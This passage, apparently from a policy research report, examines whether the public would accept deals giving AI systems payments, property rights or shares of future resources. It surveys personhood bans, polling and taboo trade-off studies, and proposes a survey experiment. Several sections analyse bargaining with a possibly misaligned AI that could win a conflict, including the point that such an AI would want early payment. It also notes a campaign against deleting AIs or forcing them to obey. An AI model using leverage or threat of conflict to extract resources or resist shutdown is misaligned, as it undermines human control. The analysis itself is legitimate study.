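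The proposal went no further, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds that more recent official reports and declarations warn of the dangers of treating AI as if it were human.

The signatories chose to sign, so they don't represent the public. Still, the proposal met organised resistance even though its stated purpose was to protect people, whereas Salib and Goldstein expect rights granted for human benefit to be easier to accept.

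### American laws against AI personhood

Legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare it non-conscious, or do both. Four had become law by 1 September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The table covers those four laws and four of the bills that had not passed.

| Bill | Effect on AI | Votes for and against | Status |
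|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | No personhood | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | Defines "person" in state law | – | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah HB 249 | No government body may grant or recognise personhood | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | Signed in March 2024 |
| Tennessee SB 837 | AI, software and machines are not "persons" | House 93–2, Senate 26–6 | Law since April 2026 |
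| Oklahoma HB 3546 | No personhood | House 94–2 | Passed the House in March 2026 |
| Ohio HB 469 | No personhood, property, marriage or company office | No floor vote | In a House committee in April 2026 |
| Missouri Senate bill | The same bans as in Ohio | No floor vote by March 2026 | Committee hearing in March 2026 |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | No marriage or other legal rights | – | Not enacted |

The Idaho and Utah votes come from the legislative history in Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026) gives the Tennessee votes by chamber, and the bill-tracking website FastDemocracy records the bill's enactment. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) gives the Oklahoma vote.

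North Dakota's place among the four is debatable. The original bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals, corporations and government bodies. Liebman explains that legislators replaced this ban with a general definition of "person" for interpreting state law. AI Frontiers still counts the result as a ban.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, sued over Utah's law in January 2025, arguing partly that it violated the separation of powers. A trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The Regulatory Review described the case as pending in June 2026, so the dismissal may have been appealed.

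### Whether these laws would block a payment

None of the four enacted laws singles out property, but AI could not own any before they passed. According to AI Frontiers, the laws have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from recognising AI personhood themselves. Utah's definition of personhood is especially broad because it covers the rights and duties of an individual and of "a person other than an individual", such as a company. Utah has therefore ruled out the company-like status that Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on.

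The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Missouri's bill would also bar AI from owning property, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026), and AI Frontiers describes a similar ban in Wisconsin's bill.

Under most of these laws, human trustees could probably still hold a payment for an AI, because the trustees would be the legal owners. Ohio's bill could threaten even that arrangement, because it would attribute all assets "associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. If a developer gave a foundation $1 million set aside for a particular model, a court could decide that the money was associated with the model. The money could then count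 as the developer's again, and the developer's creditors might claim it. The ban on controlling property might also prevent the model from telling the trustees how to spend the money.

Alternatively, a company run by AI agents could own the assets. AI Frontiers points out that the exclusion laws don't settle whether this is allowed. Ohio's bill would make it much harder by voiding any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager.

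The Regulatory Review found no expiry date in any of the laws and bills it examined. A later legislature could repeal them, but supporters of a deal would have to win a vote on AI personhood, probably against strong opposition.

### Popular demand or cheap votes

The laws broadly match opinion in the June 2026 poll, in which 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to remain a tool. But the record contains little evidence that voters demanded these laws.

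In Idaho, the agriculture industry raised the issue of non-human personhood with the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, because it feared personhood for farm animals. According to Liebman, Nichols acknowledged that nobody in the state was seeking personhood for non-humans and called her bill "proactive". Her first draft denied personhood to "animals", which literally included humans, so she had to introduce a corrected version. In Utah, a constituent suggested the bill, and its sponsor, Walt Brooks, admitted that he had laughed at the idea. Debate in both states was mainly about nature and animals. Utah's Senate passed the bill without floor debate.

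Utah's legislators also passed the bill despite signs that many residents disagreed with part of it. A witness cited a survey in which 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. Some of those supporters may have wanted protection for the lake without legal personhood, but the law may still not have reflected public opinion on everything it covered.

Later bills focused mainly on AI. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites robot chief executives, AI systems running for office and harm linked to companion chatbots. Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI* (2023) attributes North Dakota's law to fears that digital systems would replace human government. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, Thaddeus Claggett, cited the religious doctrine that only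 humans bear God's image.

The worry with the broadest appeal is probably that companies will blame their machines. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, gave the example of a company blaming its self-driving technology for a crash (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). He also said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. But a legislature can address blame without banning personhood. *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes a proposal to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility because they used AI.

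Some of the spread is also explained by states copying one another. Ohio's bill and the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* both deny that AI has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". *can ai be conscious in ohio*, which summarises a study of all the bills, reports ample evidence of coordination between states and almost no organised opposition.

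The opposition came largely from business. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists six witnesses at three hearings in October and November 2025. Three supported the bill, two took no side and one, from the technology-industry group TechNet, opposed it. In Missouri, a Chamber of Commerce representative objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and discourage investment. Businesses might oppose a ban on AI systems owning property for these reasons even if they don't want AI systems to own property.

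The votes in Tennessee's and Oklahoma's lower houses were far more one-sided than public opinion in the June poll, where 11% favoured eventual rights. Legislators risk almost nothing by voting for these bills, which take no existing right from an AI and no money from voters, while a vote against one could easily end up in an opponent's campaign advertisement. The results therefore don't show how legislators would vote if refusing a deal meant giving up a vaccine or proof that a model was dangerous.

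Some legislators may object to the word "person" more than to the underlying rights. Utah senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to remain functional without making it a person. If others think the same way about AI, a trust with an unremarkable name could attract less opposition than an AI property-rights act.

Some supporters of exclusion fear AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, testified in favor of Ohio's bill. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to the most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and list loss of control among the dangers. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute. Anyone proposing economic rights for AI on safety grounds would therefore face opponents who also worry about safety.

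### Users who defend a model

Some users have campaigned to keep an AI model available. OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, some of them because they thought of the model as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when the company said only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Only subscribers had access, so the share among them must have been higher.

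The GPT-4o protest showed that determined customers can change a company's plans. But they were defending a product they used and often paid for, and many of them might never have wanted it to own anything. A misaligned AI that the public had never used would have no such users to defend it.

A few people have founded organisations for AI rights, including the Texas businessman Michael Samadi, who set up the United Foundation of AI Rights with a chatbot called Maya. The foundation campaigns against deleting AIs or forcing them to obey, so its main demands are closer to protections than to economic rights. The right not to be switched off was one of the least popular in Lima and colleagues' survey.

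This kind of attachment can provoke a backlash. Maynard cited people trying to marry AI companions as one reason for his bill. The Digital Minds Newsletter, which follows research on AI consciousness, lists several reports of users whose chatbots reinforced delusions, including the belief that the AI was conscious or divine. Opponents could use such cases to dismiss everyone who speaks up for AI, including people who want a deal only to keep humans safe.

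### What developers have conceded

Anthropic has taken the most visible steps. In 2025, according to the newsletter, it arranged for an outside organisation to assess its models' welfare and introduced a "bail button" for a model showing signs of distress. It also made internal commitments on keeping promises and on "discretionary compute", apparently computing time for models to use as they choose. These two commitments are the most relevant to a deal because they concern whether a developer keeps its word and what it might offer. In November 2025 the company promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that training produces) of its publicly released models for as long as it exists, so a model could be retired without being permanently deleted.

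Customers have little reason to object to these measures. They gain nothing when a company deletes an old model's weights, and a bail button does not raise their subscription price. Even if nobody objected, that would be poor evidence that people would accept a payment large enough to affect prices or taxes. The company could also abandon an internal commitment without consulting anyone outside.

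Not all companies share Anthropic's approach. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has urged developers not to build systems that seem conscious, arguing that there is "zero evidence" of consciousness in today's AI. The philosopher Robert Long replied that the research Suleyman cited found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems in the near future.

Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Liebman notes that the government never released documents to prove this and that the announcement was probably a publicity stunt. It still caused outrage, because women and migrant workers there lacked full citizenship. A large payment to an AI could provoke similar anger among people who felt they had waited longer for help.

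### AI agents with money

The best-known gift to an AI agent went to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, connected to a social media account. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The bot then promoted a joke cryptocurrency, and its holdings rose to millions of dollars on paper. No law allowed the bot to own the money, so the legal owner had to be Ayrey or another person or organisation.

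A willing donor made the gift, and speculators hoping to profit supplied much of the later wealth. The public gave up nothing. There was no serious campaign to confiscate the bot's money, but this is only slight evidence of tolerance, because most people had probably never heard of it.

Agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which language models work together on open-ended tasks, have raised money for charity. Because the money went to charity, donors did not have to accept that an AI should keep anything. This resembles the experiments where people were more generous to a machine if its earnings went to a human.

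A program that holds the password to a cryptocurrency wallet may be able to spend the money in it, even though the law treats that money as someone else's. But if a thief emptied the wallet, the program could not sue to recover the money, and its human owner could decide not to sue.

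## What the evidence implies for offers of different sizes

No poll covers any of the four offers, so a forecast has to start from the closest existing survey question. For each offer, the table gives that question and what would have to be true for the answers to predict people's reactions.

| Offer | Closest survey item | Result | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small payment that trustees hold for an AI | AI should receive pay for its work (Lima and colleagues) | Average of −0.80 on a scale from −2 to 2 | People see a single payment from a company's own funds as equivalent to a wage |
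| A legal right to own assets and make contracts | AI should be able to hold assets (Lima and colleagues) | Average of −0.98, or −0.66 after a short message | Views have changed little since 2020, and getting something in return would not change them |
| A minor share of future resources | AI has 25% of the weight in a public decision (a study described in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*) | More than 60% approved | People would give wealth away for good as readily as they would share a decision |
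| Most future resources | An AI with feelings should be free to act outside the control of others (Dreksler and colleagues) | 33% agreed and 51% disagreed | The AI has feelings, and people who accept its independence would also accept its wealth |

The question on pay probably understates how acceptable a small payment would be, because a wage is a recurring cost and the developer would pay only once. Most people would have to make an effort to stop such a payment and would gain nothing by doing so. They would probably tolerate it even if a majority told pollsters they opposed it, though a sum as large as Finnveden's $1 billion would attract far more attention.

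The survey item on property rights closely matches the offer, so its low score should be given more weight. A legislature would have to vote for the change, so public opposition would directly affect its chances. Support might be higher if people knew what they would get in return, but average support stayed below zero even with the most persuasive message that Lima and colleagues tested. A bill to let AI systems own property would probably fail in most American states today.

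The item on decision-making is the weakest guide of the four, because it concerns authority that can be taken back. Reactions to a minor share of resources would depend heavily on how the offer was described. A pledge of 10% of one company's equity sounds like a corporate transaction, while "a tenth of everything, for ever" sounds like surrender. People could tolerate the same offer as they would a small payment, or resist it as they would the largest one.

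The 33% support for autonomy is more likely to be an upper limit on support for the largest offer than an estimate of it. That figure assumes an AI with feelings, and in the same survey that assumption roughly doubled support for protecting an AI's welfare. If it raised support for autonomy as much, only about 17% would want autonomy for an AI without feelings. People would also give up less by letting an AI act freely than by giving it most of the future. The Heartland poll's figure is higher, at 41%, but it concerns an AI that would govern on people's behalf.

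### If the AI would probably win a conflict

These forecasts describe a public that has never had to choose between a deal and a fight. Salib and Goldstein's example, in which a war destroys 20% of all resources, also works when the odds are uneven. If the AI would win with probability q, it can expect 0.8q of the resources from fighting, and people can expect 0.8(1 − q). Both sides should therefore prefer a deal that gives the AI any share between 0.8q and 0.8q + 0.2.

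| AI's chance of winning | Smallest share the AI should accept | Largest share people should give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% |

A public that cared only about expected resources would therefore refuse to give half of everything to a weak AI, but would agree to give 90% to one that was nearly certain to win a war. Deaths in a war would make people willing to give up even more.

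But voters would have to believe the estimate of the AI's chance of winning. Suppose negotiators have good evidence that the AI would win half the time, so it won't settle for less than 40%. A voter who thinks it has a 10% chance of winning will give up at most 28%, and so will reject a deal that the negotiators consider very good. Much of the evidence would also come from AI companies, which most Americans already suspect of wanting more power for themselves.

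A deeper problem is that the calculation puts human control on the same scale as wealth and safety, and people sometimes refuse to make that kind of comparison.

### Trades that people find outrageous

A taboo trade-off sets something that people hold sacred against money or another ordinary good. A value, religious or not, is sacred in this sense if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people find it morally offensive even to be asked how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth.

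Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, measured how strongly people react to such trades. For their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and selected 90 with consistent libertarian, conservative, liberal or socialist views. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or medical care, and nine illegal ones, including human organs, votes and American citizenship. An outrage index from 1 to 7 combined their anger, their harsh judgments of anyone who would allow the trade and their wish to punish such people. It averaged 4.48 for the forbidden trades and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. The 12 libertarians were the only group that hardly minded the forbidden trades.

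An AI might ask for political rights such as votes or citizenship. A government that sold them to an AI could outrage even people with no particular feelings about AI, because they object to anyone buying these rights.

Just thinking about the forbidden trades also made liberal and conservative students more willing to act. Tetlock and colleagues asked them to volunteer against a fictitious ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Their willingness averaged about 5.6 out of 7 if they had just judged the list of trades, and about 4.4 if they had not. Promising to volunteer is much easier than spending an evening campaigning, but the result suggests that a long public debate about selling rights to AI could lead more people to try to block the sale.

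In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had one liver for two dying boys, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. They also varied whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The table gives the average outrage at his decision on a scale from 1 to 7.

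| What the director did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money for other uses | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose between the two boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Taking a long time to decide made the director look worse when he was weighing a boy's life against money, even if he saved the boy, but better when he was weighing one life against another.

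Negotiations over an AI's share would take a long time, so it could matter a good deal which of these cases voters thought the negotiations resembled. A government that gave up some control over AI for cheaper energy would be trading control for money, while one that did so to prevent a war would be trading it for lives, which is closer to the choice between the two boys. If so, a deal would be easier to defend in public on safety grounds than on economic ones, provided people believed in the danger.

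### When a better offer makes people angrier

If a deal gave an AI 90% of an economy that had grown a thousandfold, people would still have 100 times as much as they have now. Someone who weighed only costs and benefits would gladly accept it.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* that offering benefits can increase opposition to compromise. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about. "Moral absolutists", who ruled out compromise however great the benefit to their people, made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

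The researchers then gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One set for the settlers was:

- **Basic:** Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees, and there would be two states.
- **With a material benefit:** the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **With a symbolic concession:** the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

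Material benefits reduced opposition among people who disliked the compromise but did not rule it out. Among absolutists, they increased both anger and support for violent opposition. Absolutists also reacted badly to versions that promised "peace and prosperity" and freedom from the threat of violence rather than money.

Symbolic concessions worked much better. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger among absolutist students and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. Ginges and colleagues found no sign that the concessions made participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so participants were probably responding to the gesture itself.

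Wealth and safety are the main things people would get from a deal with an AI. If some voters hold human control sacred, promising them more of either could increase their resistance. The number of such voters is unknown, because no known poll measures how many people would refuse to give up control of AI whatever they got in return. The finding that 77% of registered voters wanted AI "always" to remain a tool comes close to measuring this, but the pollster didn't ask whether an offer would change their minds.

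There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern would carry over. The settlers were considering the loss of their homes, in a conflict many had lived with all their lives. Few people are as attached to controlling AI, and some have barely thought about it. *What Sustains Wars* also warns that buying off opponents could backfire, but its subjects are violent extremists and committed fighters, who have little in common with the average voter.

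People may also give up a principle more easily than they expect. *The price of your soul* describes an auction in which participants could sell their answers to questions about their values for up to $100 in real money. Most bids were either $1 or a refusal to sell at any price. Participants were willing to sell some principles for very little, though signing a statement did not commit them to acting on it.

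An AI might also find it hard to make a convincing symbolic concession. When Palestinians renounce a sacred claim, Israelis can see that doing so is painful. An AI could formally acknowledge people's right to govern themselves, but nobody would know whether doing so was a sacrifice.

### Once a deal is in place

People might also put up with a deal they would have voted against. Few voters pay close attention to AI policy (6% named AI as one of their top two issues), and a deal that didn't raise taxes or prices would give most of them no reason to start. Once the deal was signed, keeping it would be easier than cancelling it, because opponents would need a campaign and a majority, while supporters would only need to prevent a vote.

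The way politicians describe a deal could help it survive. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. A payment to an AI might pass almost unnoticed as an amendment to trust law, and a larger concession might be acceptable if it were presented as necessary to avoid a war.

People leave companies alone without much affection for them. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 49% of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of companies for their own sake, and 29% disagreed. Support for protecting AI with feelings was only slightly lower. Hardly anyone campaigns to stop companies from owning buildings, and AI property could likewise coexist with lukewarm feelings about AI for generations. The comparison is limited because many people own shares or work for companies and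 would lose money if the law stopped protecting company property, while an AI's property would need its own defenders.

Deference to political leaders is a weaker reason to expect the public to acquiesce. Voters may follow a leader they trust, but leaders who have negotiated unpopular deals have not relied on that trust. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) recounts how Ehud Barak, then Israel's prime minister, backed away from an agreement with Syria. He reportedly said he needed time to prepare his public for a full withdrawal from the Golan Heights.

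Time alone doesn't make people accept an arrangement either. Cavatorta and colleagues asked Israelis and Palestinians to rank eight possible peace deals and the status quo. After decades of living with the status quo, 41% of Palestinians ranked it last. Among Israelis, 25% ranked it first and 17% last. People probably get used to an arrangement more easily if it leaves them reasonably well off, so living standards could matter even more for a deal's survival than for its initial approval.

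A fairly small change in opinion could also end a deal that most people ignored. Ginges and colleagues note that Hamas won the 2006 Palestinian legislative election with 44% of the vote to 41%, which gave it 57% of the seats. In an election that close, a few percent of voters, angry about an AI deal, could elect a government that would cancel it.

The argument that the public would acquiesce is strongest for a small payment, because the trustees may have spent the money before anyone organises against it. A law on AI property could be repealed at any time, although inertia would help protect it. With the largest offer, public tolerance would matter most before the handover, because once an AI controlled most resources, voters who changed their minds might be unable to take them back. An AI would therefore have a reason to demand early payment, and people would have an equally good reason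 to insist on paying slowly.

### A conjoint experiment on deals with AI

The research by Cavatorta and colleagues is also a useful model for measuring reactions to a deal directly. In spring 2022 they surveyed 1,197 Palestinians in person and 679 Israelis online, using samples designed to represent each population. Their peace deals had eight components, such as settlements, prisoners and water rights, each of which could change or stay as it was, making 256 possible deals. Each person ranked just eight deals, then placed the status quo in the ranking. The researchers used these rankings to estimate how much each side valued each change, then added up the values to get a total for each of the 256 deals.

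Both sides preferred 55 of the deals to the status quo. All 55 included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, a largely symbolic concession of the kind that worked in the study by Ginges and colleagues. But the deal with the highest joint gains also included practical benefits such as freedom of movement. Among Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew a victim, only 23 deals (29 in the paper's conclusion) were acceptable to both sides, compared with 99 among other Israelis. A single question about a "two-state solution" would not have revealed these differences, and a question about "rights for AI" has the same limitation.

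An experiment on AI could show people two offers at a time and ask which they prefer. It could vary five features at random:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| AI's share of future resources | 1%, 10%, 50% or 90% |
| Human living standards under the deal | The same as today, twice as high or ten times as high |
| Chance that people would lose a conflict without a deal | 10%, 50% or 90% |
| The AI's ability to feel | It can feel, or it can't |
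| Whether people can cancel the deal later | They can, or they can't |

These values give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 144, possible offers. The chance of losing a conflict and the AI's ability to feel describe the situation rather than the terms, so they should be the same for both offers in a pair. Choosing between the two offers then can't show whether a more dangerous AI makes people more willing to deal, so respondents should also say whether they would accept each offer or prefer no deal. To measure tolerance as well as support, the survey could ask whether they would vote for a party that promised to cancel the deal.

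The average effect of a feature is how much the probability of accepting an offer changes, on average, when that feature changes from one value to another. The average is taken across respondents and across all the combinations of the other features in the experiment. Because the values are random, researchers can estimate it with a simple subtraction:

average effect of a 90% share rather than 10% = (proportion of 90% offers accepted) − (proportion of 10% offers accepted)

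If people accepted 45% of offers with a 10% share and 20% of offers with a 90% share, the average effect of the larger share would be −25 percentage points.

With 2,000 respondents who each made five choices between two offers, the experiment would collect answers on 20,000 offers. Each of the four shares would appear about 5,000 times. If about half of the offers were acceptable, the standard error of the difference between two shares would be

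√(0.5 × 0.5/5,000 + 0.5 × 0.5/5,000) = 0.01,

or one percentage point. The margin of error would be about two points. This treats all the answers as independent, although each person gives ten of them. The true standard error could be larger, especially if people disagreed about how much the AI's share mattered, so the analysis would have to allow for this clustering. Even at 1.5 points, the experiment could reliably detect fairly modest differences between shares.

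An average effect can be small even when groups react in opposite ways. Suppose that 46% of respondents were absolutists about human control, the same proportion as among the settlers, and that higher living standards made them 10 points less likely to accept a deal. If higher living standards made everyone else 10 points more likely to accept, the average effect would be 0.54 × 10 − 0.46 × 10, or 0.8 points. Researchers would probably conclude that living standards hardly mattered, even though they affected both groups. The survey should therefore ask whether any benefit could justify giving up control of AI, and report the two groups separately. With about 920 absolutists and 1,080 others, the standard error for a difference between two shares would be only about 1.5 points within each group.

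The experiment could also test whether people accept arrangements that already exist. Half the respondents would read that a government was proposing each deal, and half that the deal had been in force for ten years. This comparison would be less precise, because each person would see only one version. Its standard error would be between 0.7 and 2.2 points, depending on how similar each person's ten answers were.

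The results would be most useful for minor shares, where the current evidence is weakest. If acceptance hardly fell between 1% and 10% but dropped sharply at 50%, negotiators would have some room to raise a small offer. If acceptance was low even at 1%, people would be objecting to giving an AI anything at all, and offering a smaller share would not help much.

Respondents would still be imagining the danger, and they could easily read about a 90% chance of losing a war on a screen without taking it seriously. Repeating the survey after a developer had made a large payment to an AI would help, because people would then have a real case in mind.
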